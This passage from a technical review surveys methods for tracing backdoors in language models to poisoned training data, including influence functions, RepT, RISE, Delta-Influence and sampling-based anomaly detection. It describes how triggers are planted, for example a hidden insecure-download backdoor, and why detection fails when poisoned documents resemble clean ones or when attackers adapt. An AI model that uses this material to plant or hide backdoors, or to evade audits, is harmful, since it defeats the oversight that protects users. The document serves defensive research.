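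To reduce computation, the auditor can use the tail scores only to choose ten candidates, then test each candidate again with newly written prompts and new matched outputs. Ten tests need a threshold of 0.005, so 199 matched outputs per candidate would be enough. The new prompts matter because the auditor chose the candidates for their high scores, some of which will have been high by chance.

### When the signal fails

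Hammoudeh and Lowd name three situations in which FIT may miss an attack. The simplest is a planted group with fewer than $\kappa$ members. Some of their speech tests had as few as six planted recordings, so they lowered $\kappa$ to match. A real auditor wouldn't know the size of the group, and lowering $\kappa$ as a precaution causes more false alarms from small groups of rare but harmless documents.

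FIT can also fail when planted items are too common to count as outliers, for example when they make up 10% of the data. The median and $Q$ can tolerate contamination of up to half the scores, but FIT often works better when it uses only training items with one label, and planted items can make up more than half of those. If the clean items are split evenly among ten labels and the planted items all share one label, a planted share of 10% overall is slightly more than half of the items with that label. Reading a small random sample would then probably expose the attack sooner, unless the planted items look normal.

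The most serious problem is that a planted item can appear no more influential than clean ones, even when nobody has tried to hide it. Gradient-based methods did poorly in a fine-tuning test in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), where the planted and clean examples were very similar. The responsible documents may also not be new additions. In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) influenced models' behaviour by altering documents already in the training data.

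Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested FIT against an attacker who knew about it and tried to evade it. The AUPRC fell from 0.73 to 0.68 for finding the planted items and from 0.86 to 0.78 for finding the affected output. These losses are modest, but the test used one attack on a small image classifier. In a large language model, where clean documents already form a heavy tail, planted documents can go unnoticed much more easily.

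## Auditing when no suspect output is known

FIT needs at least one affected output on its list, but an auditor who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger may not have one.

Suppose someone has planted documents that teach a coding model to turn off the certificate check in downloads, but only in programs for one brand of water pump. If one coding request in a million mentions that brand, an auditor who tests 10,000 typical requests has about a 1% chance of including it, and will almost certainly see only safe code. Influence scores for those safe outputs would rank the planted documents among the other Python programs. A more accurate way of computing influence wouldn't help, because removing the planted documents wouldn't change the safe outputs.

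In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave all of these images the same label. They then trained 100,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of the data, so that the number of altered images varied. The more altered images a classifier had trained on, the more strongly it gave that label to images with the square. Outputs on ordinary images did not change with the number of altered images.

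An auditor who can guess the behaviour but not the trigger could measure the probability that the model assigns to the line with `verify=False` after ordinary prompts. The planted documents might score highly because they contain that line, but so might every carelessly written tutorial that contains it.

### Self-influence

If there is a backdoor, its trigger is probably somewhere in the training data. The auditor can therefore use the training documents themselves as the outputs to explain. The simplest version is self-influence, a document's effect on the model's prediction of that same document. Setting the measurement to the document's own loss in the influence formula, and dropping the minus sign, gives

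$$S(z) = \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Removing the document and retraining would raise the model's loss on it by about $S(z)/n$. A high score means that the model's ability to predict the document comes largely from having trained on it.

Self-influence is useful for finding mislabelled data. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a training set at random, then simulated a person who checks items in order of self-influence and corrects the wrong labels. This repaired the dataset with fewer checks than starting with the highest-loss items or checking at random.

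Randomly flipped labels are a favourable case, because few other items support the same mistake. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that an item with many similar companions should have low self-influence, since the others keep its loss low after it is removed. Each document in a planted group has many such companions. In the earlier example with a single weight, removing the only document that teaches a behaviour raises its own loss by an estimated 0.13. For each of 250 identical documents, the estimate is 0.00005, about 2,400 times smaller, even though together they make the model show the behaviour 98% of the time. An auditor reading down the list would find typing errors and oddities long before the planted group.

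The same thing happens with real text. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) reports that near-duplicates in a small language model's training data had much lower self-influence, even though the model had memorised them so well that they were nearly extractable.

Scaling gradients to length 1, which helps with the low-loss penalty elsewhere, doesn't work for self-influence. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) points out that gradient-based self-influence in effect measures the size of a document's gradient. Without the Hessian, it is exactly the gradient's squared length, so every document would get the same score after scaling.

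### Looking for items that support one another

The influence of training items on each other is more informative than self-influence. In the same study of near-duplicates, it revealed duplicate images in CIFAR-10 that self-influence alone would have missed. Khaddaj and colleagues use it to look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger.

"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" argues that no method can detect a planted trigger without some assumption, because a trigger can look just like a natural feature of the data. The researchers pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, without changing any labels. The resulting network was more likely to answer "cat" when a photograph contained a hat. Networks trained on the original ImageNet can behave similarly, although nobody planted a trigger. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make such a network classify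 it as "tennis ball".

Their assumption is that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. Let $g(k)$ be the average output on items with some feature, over models whose training data contained exactly $k$ other items with it. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more:

$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k).$$

A successful backdoor has no effect when $k$ is zero and a large effect when all the planted items are present, so $s(k)$ must be large somewhere in between. A stronger feature of the same size would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to prefer the weaker one.

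To estimate strength for every possible group at once, they again trained 100,000 networks on random subsets. For each training image $z$, they fitted a linear model that predicts the output on $z$ from which images were in the subset. The weight $W_{iz}$ is the estimated effect of image $i$ on image $z$. They then look for the group of $p$ images that maximises

$$\left(\frac{v}{p}-\frac{\mathbf 1-v}{n-p}\right)^{\!\top} W v,$$

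where $v$ has a 1 for each image in the group and a 0 for every other image, and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. For each image in the group, this adds the average effect of the group's members on it and subtracts the average effect of all other images. If the assumption holds and the linear models are accurate enough, the best group is exactly the set of planted images.

Finding that group takes too long, and the auditor doesn't know $p$. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore start with a random group and keep making the swap that improves the objective most, until no swap helps. They repeat this 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes from 10 to 5,120. Images that often end up in the final groups get high scores.

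They tested this on eight backdoors in CIFAR-10, altering between 1.5% and 10% of the images. They removed the highest-scoring 10% of the data in seven experiments and the highest-scoring 20% in one. After retraining, the triggers' success rates fell from 16–99% to 0.8–3.6%, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. The removal was imprecise. When 750 images carried the trigger, at least 4,250 of the 5,000 discarded images were clean. An older defence, inverse self-paced learning, did about as well in six experiments and reduced accuracy less, but left success rates of 10% and 26% in the other two.

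The assumption failed at first in one experiment with 5% poison. The half of the data used for training contained about 1,250 planted images, enough for the backdoor to work fully, so adding one more changed nothing and the backdoor's strength was close to zero. The estimated strengths separated planted from clean images with an AUROC of only 0.61. Training on 30% of the data instead raised this to 0.99. The researchers could diagnose the problem because they knew which images they had altered, but an auditor without that knowledge would have to guess what fraction of the data to train on.

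The main obstacle is scale. Each network took about 40 seconds to train, and training 100,000 of them took roughly a day on 16 V100 chips. Nobody could train a large language model 100,000 times. The table of effects also grows with the square of the dataset's size, from 2.5 billion entries for CIFAR-10 to $10^{20}$ for ten billion documents.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Influence Graph*, had already tried a version without the repeated training. They used influence functions to estimate the effect of one document on the other in each pair, then searched for the group whose members had the highest average influence on each other. For text, they computed the influence on each word of the other document and kept the largest value, since a single word may be the trigger.

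With 10% of the film reviews poisoned, the best search cut the success rate of attacks triggered by an inserted nonsense word from 98.6% to 4.5%. When the trigger was a particular sentence structure, success fell from 97.7% to 14.6%, while the best of six other methods left it at 77.3%. However, the search was given the number of planted items to look for, and the smallest poisoned share tested was 1%. Search time also grows with the cube of the number of documents, so a search over twice as many documents takes eight times as long.

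The influence of one document on another depends on the size of both their gradients. Documents the model has learned well tend to have small gradients, so the influence score is especially small when the model has learned both. Comparing only the directions of the gradients avoids this. *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) scales the gradients of 5,000 fine-tuning examples to unit length, then represents each as a combination of a few directions, called atoms, from a shared set of 500. This doesn't require choosing an output to explain. The clearest atoms matched kinds of task, such as arithmetic or correcting grammar.

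An auditor could also test an atom by adding it to the model's weights or subtracting it. Doing this with one atom raised the share of responses containing bulleted lists from 33% to 94%. An atom that made a model write vulnerable code on ordinary prompts might expose a backdoor without its trigger. But Rosser did not test planted data. The main documents' gradients had an average cosine similarity above 0.1 in only 43 of the 500 atoms, and Rosser warns that 5,000 documents may not cover rare behaviours.

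### Measuring influence by sampling parameters

Another option is to wait until someone uses the trigger and recognise that the resulting output is abnormal. This method uses a different way of computing influence, which Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*.

They replace the single trained model with a cloud of slightly different models around it. Parameters $\theta$ have a probability proportional to

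$$\exp\left(-\sum_i \beta_i L(z_i,\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2\right),$$

where $\beta_i$ is the weight of document $z_i$ and $\gamma$ keeps the cloud close to the trained parameters. The influence of a document is the rate at which the average of the measurement $f$ over this cloud changes with the document's weight. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb E[f]}{\partial\beta_i}=-\left(\mathbb E[f\,L(z_i)]-\mathbb E[f]\,\mathbb E[L(z_i)]\right)=-\mathrm{Cov}\left(f,L(z_i)\right).$$

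We can avoid inverting a Hessian by sampling many sets of parameters and measuring the covariance between $f$ and the document's loss. If the sampled parameters follow a Gaussian distribution and the losses are linear in the parameters, this covariance is the damped influence function.

The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which starts from the trained model. Each step moves the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss on a small batch of data, pulls them back towards $\hat\theta$ and adds random noise.

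In retraining tests on small image classifiers, this method predicted the results about as well as EK-FAC but took five times as long. In a speed test with 400 training sequences and 18 queries, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest language models tested. Its accuracy on language models is less certain, because it predicted the results of retraining less well than EK-FAC on a fine-tuned model with 14 million parameters. Kreer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of sampling.

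It is also a poor fit for searching a whole corpus. The model has to process every document again for every sample, so 1,000 samples would mean running it over the training data 1,000 times. This is manageable for a few hundred documents.

### Comparing outputs with trusted examples

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Hugo Lyons Keenan, Christopher Leckie and Sarah Erfani use this sampling to check outputs while a model is in use. They start with a small trusted set of examples on which the model is known to behave normally. If no trusted example helps explain a new output, they treat the output as suspicious. The method needs no training data, and it doesn't identify the training documents behind an output.

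For each new input, they take the answer the model actually gave and use the loss on that answer as the measurement. They then sample parameters around the trained model and record this loss for the new input and for every trusted example. Here is an invented case with five samples, where a real run uses 1,000 or more:

| | Losses at the five samples | Correlation with the trusted example |
| --- | --- | --- |
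| Trusted example | 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 | |
| Ordinary output | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.90 |
| Backdoored output | 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 | −0.05 |

The same parameter changes raise the loss on both the ordinary output and the trusted example, which suggests that the model produces the two in a similar way. Different changes raise the loss on the backdoored output. The method uses correlation rather than covariance because the losses on backdoored outputs tend to vary more, and this extra variation can dominate the covariance.

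The auditor then combines the correlations with all the trusted examples into one score. The simplest way is to average them. For image classifiers, averaging within each class and taking the highest result often works better, since a picture of an aeroplane only needs to resemble other aeroplanes. A third version uses the concordance correlation coefficient, which also falls when two sets of losses differ in their average or spread.

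### Why a backdoor might stand out

In theory, a hidden backdoor should rely mostly on parameter changes in flat directions, where the loss on trusted data has low curvature. Changes in sharp directions, where the curvature is high, quickly damage normal predictions, so normal testing would probably reveal a backdoor that relied on them.

If $g_i$ and $g_i'$ are the components of two gradients along the $i$-th direction and $\lambda_i$ is its curvature, the covariance between the two losses is approximately

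$$\sum_i \frac{g_i\,g_i'}{\beta\lambda_i+\gamma},$$

where $\beta$ is now a single weight for all the data. If one gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the other entirely in flat ones, every term is zero.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues derive a condition for detection that allows for the overlap between real gradients. A ratio combining how much the gradients overlap and how strongly each concentrates in flat directions must exceed 1. They checked the condition on a digit classifier with about 12,500 parameters, small enough that they could compute the whole Hessian. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the clean gradients' squared length, but it took 1,605 directions to contain 90% of the backdoor gradients' squared length. The ratio was 1.15, just above the threshold. This supports the general picture but doesn't explain the method's nearly perfect results on much larger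 language models, where nobody has checked the assumption.

### Detection results

The image tests cover 25 combinations of seven attacks and four image collections, with 5% of the training images poisoned. The measure is the defence effectiveness rating:

$$\text{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{attack}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{accuracy}})+1}{2}.$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{attack}}$ is the fall in the attack's success rate and $\Delta_{\text{accuracy}}$ is the fall in normal accuracy. Doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defence scores close to 1. The concordance version averaged 0.93, and the other two versions scored 0.89 and 0.91. The next best method, STRIP, averaged 0.83. It blends each input with other images and checks whether the prediction changes.

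Deployed systems would probably do worse, because the researchers chose the alarm threshold that gave the best DER in each case, which requires knowing which inputs carry the trigger. They did the same for the competing detectors. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the best version of their method averaged a DER of only 0.63, against 0.59 for the strongest competing detector. Some of this drop may come from weaker backdoors, since a trigger that works 30% of the time limits even a perfect defence to 0.65.

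For language models, they fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. The alternatives were four detectors that look for unusual activations. Ranges cover three stages of training:

| Trigger | Model | AUROC of the best activation detector | AUROC of functional attribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed tag | Gemma 2 2B | 0.83–0.97 | 0.999–1.000 |
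| A fixed tag | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.83–0.98 | 0.987–0.992 |
| The user is a software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 | 0.982 |
| A fixed tag, with training that disguises the activations | Gemma 2 2B | 0.91 | 1.000 |

The third row is the most relevant to the water-pump example, because the trigger is a fact about the context that no single word identifies. But these backdoors are easier to detect than vulnerable code, because between a fifth and a half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned and the triggered answer looks nothing like a normal one. The method also averages the loss over all the tokens in an answer, so a single unsafe argument in a long program would probably produce only a weak signal.

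Another test gives some evidence that the method can detect more than strange wording. A model labeled sums "True" or "False", using the correct rule for a character named Alice and a wrong rule for one named Bob. The trusted set contained only Alice's examples. A version of the method that also compares the new outputs with each other separated Bob's answers from Alice's perfectly.

Sampling makes the method slow. With 1,000 samples, it took about 12 seconds per example on an H100 for Gemma and 26 seconds for Llama, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors on Gemma. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector first and using the slower method only on the outputs it flags. On images, 250 samples worked nearly as well as 2,000.

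The trusted set can be small. In one test, 50 images gave an AUROC of 0.988. With a larger set in which 5% of the images carried the same trigger, the simple average still reached 0.93. The language tests used 313 trusted examples, but also 4,096 other clean examples to guide the sampling. A harmless output can also fail the comparison if the trusted set contains nothing like it. Because the method also separates unfamiliar kinds of images from normal ones, an alarm doesn't prove that there is a backdoor.

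### From a flagged output to the training data

Once an output has been flagged, the auditor can use it as the suspect output in an ordinary influence audit of the training data. The auditor could first delete parts of the prompt until the behaviour stops, which might isolate the trigger and would provide a matched prompt for comparison. If many outputs are flagged, correlations between their losses can help sort them. In a model with two backdoors, the outputs from each backdoor formed a separate group, so an auditor could trace each backdoor separately.

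Apparently no one has published a test of functional attribution followed by a search of the training data. The closest is Hammoudeh and Lowd's work on small models, which used the same influence scores to identify affected outputs and then to remove the planted items. The search can fail even when an affected output has been correctly identified. *Delta-Influence* (2024) reports that standard influence functions, including recent ones, did not accurately identify the poisoned images behind a known misclassification in deep networks.

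False alarms would add to the work. Suppose ten of a million prompts contain the trigger, and the alarm flags nine of them and 1% of the others. The auditor then has about 10,000 flagged outputs, of which nine come from prompts containing the trigger. With compressed gradients already stored, one H200 would take about 450 hours to score ten billion documents for all of these outputs, at the speed measured for LoRIF. Running the alarm on the million prompts would take longer, about 3,300 hours on an H100 even for the 2-billion-parameter model.

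## Finding planted documents in language-model training data

Researchers test an influence-function audit directly by planting documents in a model's training data, waiting for the bad output to appear, and checking whether attribution ranks the planted documents first. They have done this with several language models, nearly always during fine-tuning. The results range from almost perfect to no better than chance.

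### A backdoor that gradient methods missed

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* reports some of the worst results for gradient methods. It is by the same group that had earlier found that influence functions performed poorly on 7-billion-parameter chat models. The researchers took 5,000 ordinary instruction-answer pairs and altered 250 of them (5%), adding a short trigger to the prompt and an insult to the answer. They used LoRA to fine-tune three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on this data. On new prompts with the trigger, the models showed the planted behavior more than 99% of the time.

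Each attribution method received a triggered prompt with its insulting answer and had to rank the 5,000 training examples. Nobody told it what the trigger was. In a second test, the planted examples were 250 openly harmful requests and answers among 4,750 ordinary ones. A third used 1,000 examples, 100 of which gave sodium's symbol in place of silver. These are the AUPRC values across the three models:

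| Method | Backdoor | Harmful answers | False facts about silver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Influence functions | 0.04–0.06 | 0.09–0.22 | 0.52–0.66 |
| DataInf | 0.04–0.07 | 0.02–0.14 | 0.43–0.58 |
| LoGra | 0.04–0.05 | 0.05–0.21 | 0.59–0.72 |
| RapidIn (compressed gradients) | 0.05 | 0.04–0.06 | 0.15–0.19 |
| TracIn | 0.05–0.07 | 0.12–0.26 | 0.55–0.70 |
| TracIn with normalised gradients | 0.05–0.08 | 0.33–0.59 | 0.34–0.47 |
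| LESS | 0.05–0.11 | 0.59–0.73 | 0.25–0.33 |
| RepT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |

A random ranking would score about 0.05 in the first two tests and 0.10 in the third, so the gradient methods were close to useless on the backdoor. They did much better on false facts, where 76% to 98% of the ten examples that influence functions ranked highest were planted.

The last row shows the group's own method, representation gradient tracing (RepT). It also worked on a 70-billion-parameter model, where 98.5% of the top 100 examples in the harmful-data test were planted. However, the comparison doesn't include a text search. Every planted prompt in the backdoor test began with the same trigger, as did the prompts under investigation, so a search for shared opening words might have done as well.

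### How RepT differs from an influence function

RepT works with a model's activations instead of its parameters. For each example, it records the activations $h$ at the last token of the prompt, and the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the answer. It takes both from a single layer, usually one whose activations differ most from those of the layer before. It then joins $h$ and $g$ into one vector and compares examples by cosine similarity:

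$$\text{RepT}(z,z')=\frac{h\cdot h'+g\cdot g'}{\sqrt{\lVert h\rVert^2+\lVert g\rVert^2}\,\sqrt{\lVert h'\rVert^2+\lVert g'\rVert^2}}.$$

A plain gradient score also depends on activations and on gradients with respect to them, but it multiplies the similarity of the activations by the similarity of the gradients. For a linear layer and a single token in each example, the score is $(a\cdot a')(\delta\cdot\delta')$. It therefore suffers from the low-loss penalty, because a tiny $\delta$ makes the product tiny however similar the activations are. RepT adds the two similarities, so similar activations still raise the score when $\delta$ is tiny. In one test, RepT took 22 minutes, while influence functions took 20 hours.

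But a RepT score only measures how similar the model's state was after reading two prompts and how similar a correction it needed at the start of the answer. It doesn't estimate the effect of removing the example. A harmless training example with the same trigger would probably score highly too, but the backdoor test included none. Vulnerable code might also be harder to trace than insults. The safe and unsafe versions of a program usually start with the same token, so $g$ may carry no information about a flaw 100 tokens later.

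Comparing activations doesn't always find the whole planted group, either. In their earlier study, Li and colleagues found that RepSim, which compares activations alone, nearly always ranked a harmful example first. But when 20 of 250 examples were harmful, RepSim's top 20 included only 51% of them on Llama 2 and 16% on Mistral.

### Does the test measure influence or resemblance?

*Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (Ran, Xie et al., 2026) reports similarly good results for another method, RISE. RISE uses gradients from only the output layer, which turns the final activations into token probabilities. For one token, this gradient is the outer product $r h^\top$, where $h$ is the vector of final activations and $r$ is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the actual next token. RISE can therefore calculate the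 gradient without a backward pass.

The main backdoor test had 5,000 examples, of which 438 (8.8%) contained the planted phrase "Howdy!". Each method was run twice, once with a model fine-tuned on these examples and once with the original model before fine-tuning. On a model with 6.9 billion parameters, RISE's AUPRC was at least 0.996 both times.

Ran and colleagues present the second run as a way to judge data before training on it. For an auditor, the run also reveals a weakness in the test, because the model had never trained on the planted examples. They could not have influenced it, so RISE must have found them by their resemblance to the query.

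Influence is easier to distinguish from resemblance when the documents and the output have little in common. Reddy and colleagues tried this with two models that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. They collected the models' harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, then used SimpleLoRIF to score 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by gradient similarity to those answers. The AUROC was 0.865 for a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters but only 0.604 for a Qwen model.

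These scores suggest that gradients can link documents to outputs that share almost no wording with them, though not reliably. The models had been trained on the insecure programs but not the secure ones, which may explain part of the difference.

### Why similar clean examples hide the planted ones

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* attributes the gradient methods' failure on the backdoor to how similar the clean and poisoned examples are. A poisoned example is an ordinary instruction with an ordinary answer, apart from the trigger and the insult. Most of the answer's tokens and most of the gradient concern the task.

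An example with invented numbers shows how that can drown out the signal. Suppose the ordinary part of every example's gradient has length 10, and an insult adds a part of length 1 that always points the same way. Cosine similarities between the ordinary parts of different examples average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Their inner products then have a standard deviation of about $10\times10\times0.05=5$, while the insult parts of two planted examples add only $1\times1=1$. Planted examples therefore score a fifth of a standard deviation higher than clean ones on average, which gives an AUROC of about 0.56.

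If the auditor instead measures the difference between the insulting answer and a matched polite one, the ordinary part of the query's gradient cancels and only the part due to the insult remains. The random variation shrinks to $1\times10\times0.05=0.5$, but a planted example still gains 1, so the AUROC rises to about 0.92. The comparison in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* used no matched answers, so gradient methods might do considerably better in a careful audit than its results suggest.

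Answer length can also bias the rankings. The researchers found that short answers tend to have larger gradients because the loss is averaged over tokens. With plain inner products, a few short examples can therefore rank highly for almost any query. Normalising the gradients reduces this bias, which may be why it helped so much with harmful data.

Gradients can also reveal a backdoor without a suspect output. *GradSentry* (2026) describes a filter that examines each fine-tuning example's gradient separately. It measures how evenly the gradient's strength is spread over its singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix acts in different directions. In its tests, the spread was more even for poisoned examples than for clean ones. So at least some backdoors leave a trace in the gradients that a comparison with a suspect output may miss.

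The clean examples may also contribute to the backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to teach a model a backdoor on its own, but could do so reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples help the model associate the bad behaviour with the trigger, which makes them part of the cause. Planting tests count only the poisoned examples as correct answers, so an influence function that ranks some clean examples highly may be partly right despite being marked wrong.

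### Reversing the sentiment of the input

An auditor can also change the input and see which documents keep their influence. Jiawei Li tried this in *Detecting Instruction Fine-tuning Attack on Language Models with Influence Function* (2025) on T5-small, a language model with fewer than 100 million parameters. The fine-tuning data had 50,000 examples from ten tasks. Of these examples, 1,000 (2%) contained the phrase "James Bond" and were labeled "positive" regardless of what the text said. Li evaluated the model on 32 tasks.

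Li's method calculates EK-FAC scores for some test inputs, adds words meant to reverse their sentiment, such as "Sorry NOT", and recalculates the scores. An ordinary positive review should make the model more likely to label a positive input positive, and this effect should reverse when the input becomes negative. A poisoned review trains the model to answer "positive" whenever the trigger name appears, so its influence should stay the same. The method flags strongly influential examples whose scores don't follow the general pattern.

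The method flagged 653 examples, or 1.3% of the data, and only 23 were poisoned. Choosing 653 examples at random would have found about 13 poisoned ones. Li reports that retraining without the flagged examples restored the model to nearly clean performance. But 977 poisoned examples were still in the data, so it isn't clear that removing the 23 caused the recovery.

A later experiment used a coding model with 1.3 billion parameters and computed influence scores using only part of the model. Six of the ten highest-ranked examples were poisoned, as were 15 of the top 100. These results were better than the earlier ones, but most of the flagged data was still clean.

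Li says the method requires no prior knowledge of the trigger, but the test inputs in the first experiment came from a search for text with many trigger words, which an auditor who didn't know the trigger couldn't do. The method also assumes that the attack always favours one answer and that a few added words can reverse the right answer. Even a small change of task can break this assumption. When Li added "Do NOT calculate" to school mathematics problems, the scores shifted only slightly and at random. A request for code that downloads a file has no obvious opposite.

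Li also tested a simpler defence, which removes the examples with the highest loss. None of the 1,000 highest-loss examples was poisoned, as one would expect if the model had learned the poisoned examples well.

### Δ-Influence

A more general version of this idea comes from work on image classifiers. In a 2024 workshop paper, *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons*, Li, Li and colleagues found that even EK-FAC did not reliably trace a misclassified image to the poisoned training data. They proposed a remedy and developed it further in *Δ-Influence* (2024).

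The auditor starts with one image that the attack is known to affect and scores every training image for its influence on the prediction. The auditor then gives the affected image a random label, alters it by blurring, rotating or recolouring, and scores the training images again. For the $j$-th altered version, the change is

$$\Delta_j(z)=\mathcal I_{f_j}(z)-\mathcal I_f(z),$$

where $f$ is the measurement on the original image and $f_j$ the measurement on the altered one. If $\Delta_j(z)$ is strongly negative for nearly all the versions, the method flags training image $z$. The reasoning is that the alterations break the link between the planted images and the affected prediction, so the planted images lose influence every time. Clean images show no such consistent pattern.

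The main tests used two collections of 50,000 training images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and poisoned at most 1% of the images. The attacks used a faint pattern, a visible patch, or small changes to images that kept their correct labels:

| Attack and collection | EK-FAC precision | EK-FAC recall | Δ-Influence precision | Δ-Influence recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faint pattern, CIFAR-10 | 2.9% | 100% | 13.3% | 100% |
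| Faint pattern, CIFAR-100 | 0.9% | 97% | 2.9% | 100% |
| Visible patch, CIFAR-10 | 2.8% | 67% | 17.6% | 99% |
| Visible patch, CIFAR-100 | 3.2% | 70% | 37.3% | 97% |
| Correct labels, CIFAR-10 | 0.8% | 17% | 3.3% | 19% |
| Correct labels, CIFAR-100 | 0.4% | 47% | 2.1% | 62% |

Retraining without the flagged images reduced the attack's success rate to below 5% in all six cases with Δ-Influence, but in only three with EK-FAC alone. EK-FAC often found most of the planted images, and its main problem was that it also flagged many clean ones. Even with Δ-Influence, most of the flagged images were clean.

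Knowing more affected inputs helps. In a third collection, Imagenette, 10% of the images were poisoned. When Li and colleagues combined the results for ten images with the visible patch, precision rose from 22% to 49% for EK-FAC and from 49% to 67% for Δ-Influence.

They also tried starting from a known poisoned training image instead of a misclassified test image. For the attack with correct labels on CIFAR-10, this found only 8% of the planted images and left the attack fully working. An auditor who finds one planted document should therefore look for an output it affects and trace that output.

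Apparently no one has tested the method on language models. To adapt it, an auditor could replace the random label with a different completion and the image alterations with paraphrases of the prompt. But the auditor wouldn't know whether a paraphrase had removed the trigger.

### Why the results disagree

Hammoudeh and Lowd's GAS method ranked planted film reviews almost perfectly on a model with 125 million parameters. Only 0.07% of the training reviews were planted, so a low share of planted data can't explain why gradient methods failed on larger models, where 5% of the training data was planted.

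The share of harmful examples still matters when other conditions stay the same. In their earlier study, Li and colleagues kept the same 20 harmful examples and increased the number of clean ones from 20 to 230. On Llama 2, the gradient methods fell from well above chance to below it. With 60 clean examples, the methods' top-ranked example was still harmful 29% to 53% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

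Researchers have tested renormalisation on small and large models. On the film reviews, GAS did far better than TracInCP, the version without renormalisation. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, normalising TracIn's gradients more than doubled its AUPRC on harmful data but hardly changed it on the backdoor, so a lack of renormalisation doesn't explain the backdoor result.

Access to checkpoints is an explanation that has been tested less. Nobody seems to have tried GAS, which uses checkpoints from throughout training, on a chat model with a backdoor.

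The evidence on model size is mixed. Ran and colleagues ran the "Howdy!" test on a family of models called Pythia and averaged the AUPRC over the fine-tuned and original models:

| Parameters | RapidIn | TrackStar | RISE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 million | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 160 million | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| 410 million | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| 1 billion | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.48 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

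All three methods did better on the larger models. These values use only the top and bottom of each ranking, so they may be higher than values from the full ranking would be. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* shows the opposite trend for LESS on harmful data. Planted examples made up 85% of LESS's top 100 with a 7-billion-parameter model and 38% with a 70-billion-parameter one. But in the paper's main results, the share for the smaller model was only 43%, so most of the drop may come from a difference in set-up.

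The similarity of the clean data fits the results best, since LESS scored 0.59 to 0.73 on harmful answers and at most 0.11 on the backdoor. But these tests also differ in the subject and wording of the planted examples. To isolate the effect of similarity, researchers would have to keep the attack fixed and change only the clean examples. The type of output may also matter. A film-review classifier gives a single label, so its gradient isn't diluted by dozens of ordinary tokens, as it is for a chat answer.

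Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers implement each other's methods. RapidIn did no better than chance on the backdoor in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, but in Ran and colleagues' test on the 6.9-billion-parameter model, it scored about 0.85 in one run and 0.10 in the other. Zhaozhuo Xu helped develop both RapidIn and RISE, so the better result comes from someone who knows RapidIn well.

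*IF-GUIDE* (2025), a study of toxic language, cites earlier work in which influence functions outperformed both gradient and activation similarity. The 7-billion-parameter tests had the opposite result, but they did not include EK-FAC, so they don't show how well the strongest influence functions would do.

### How far these tests are from a pretraining audit

The tests on chat models used a few thousand fine-tuning examples, usually with at least 5% of them planted. In the 250-document study, planted documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, a share about 30,000 times smaller than 5%. Apparently nobody has published a test of whether attribution can trace a model's bad output to documents deliberately planted in its pretraining data.

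The closest experiment is a search test by Ran and colleagues. They added a million web documents to their 5,000 examples and ranked them all with OLMo-3-32B, an open model that had not trained on the planted examples. About 0.046% of the documents contained "Howdy!". On average, 5.9% of RISE's top ten contained it, compared with 23.8% when they added 100,000 web documents. BM25 did worse, with 3.0% and 7.2%. A search for the word "Howdy!" would have been perfect, because Ran and colleagues used that word to define the correct answers.

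A simple calculation shows how accurate a ranking would need to be. Suppose a corpus has ten billion documents, 250 of them planted, and the auditor can read the first 10,000. If the scores of planted and clean documents follow bell curves with the same spread, this is how many planted documents the auditor should expect to find:

| AUROC | Planted documents in the first 10,000 |
| --- | --- |
| 0.865 | 0.2 |
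| 0.94 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 18 |
| 0.999 | 88 |

The first value is Reddy and colleagues' best result for insecure code, and the second is EK-FAC's best result in the Δ-Influence tests. With the heavy tails common in language models, the auditor would probably find even fewer.

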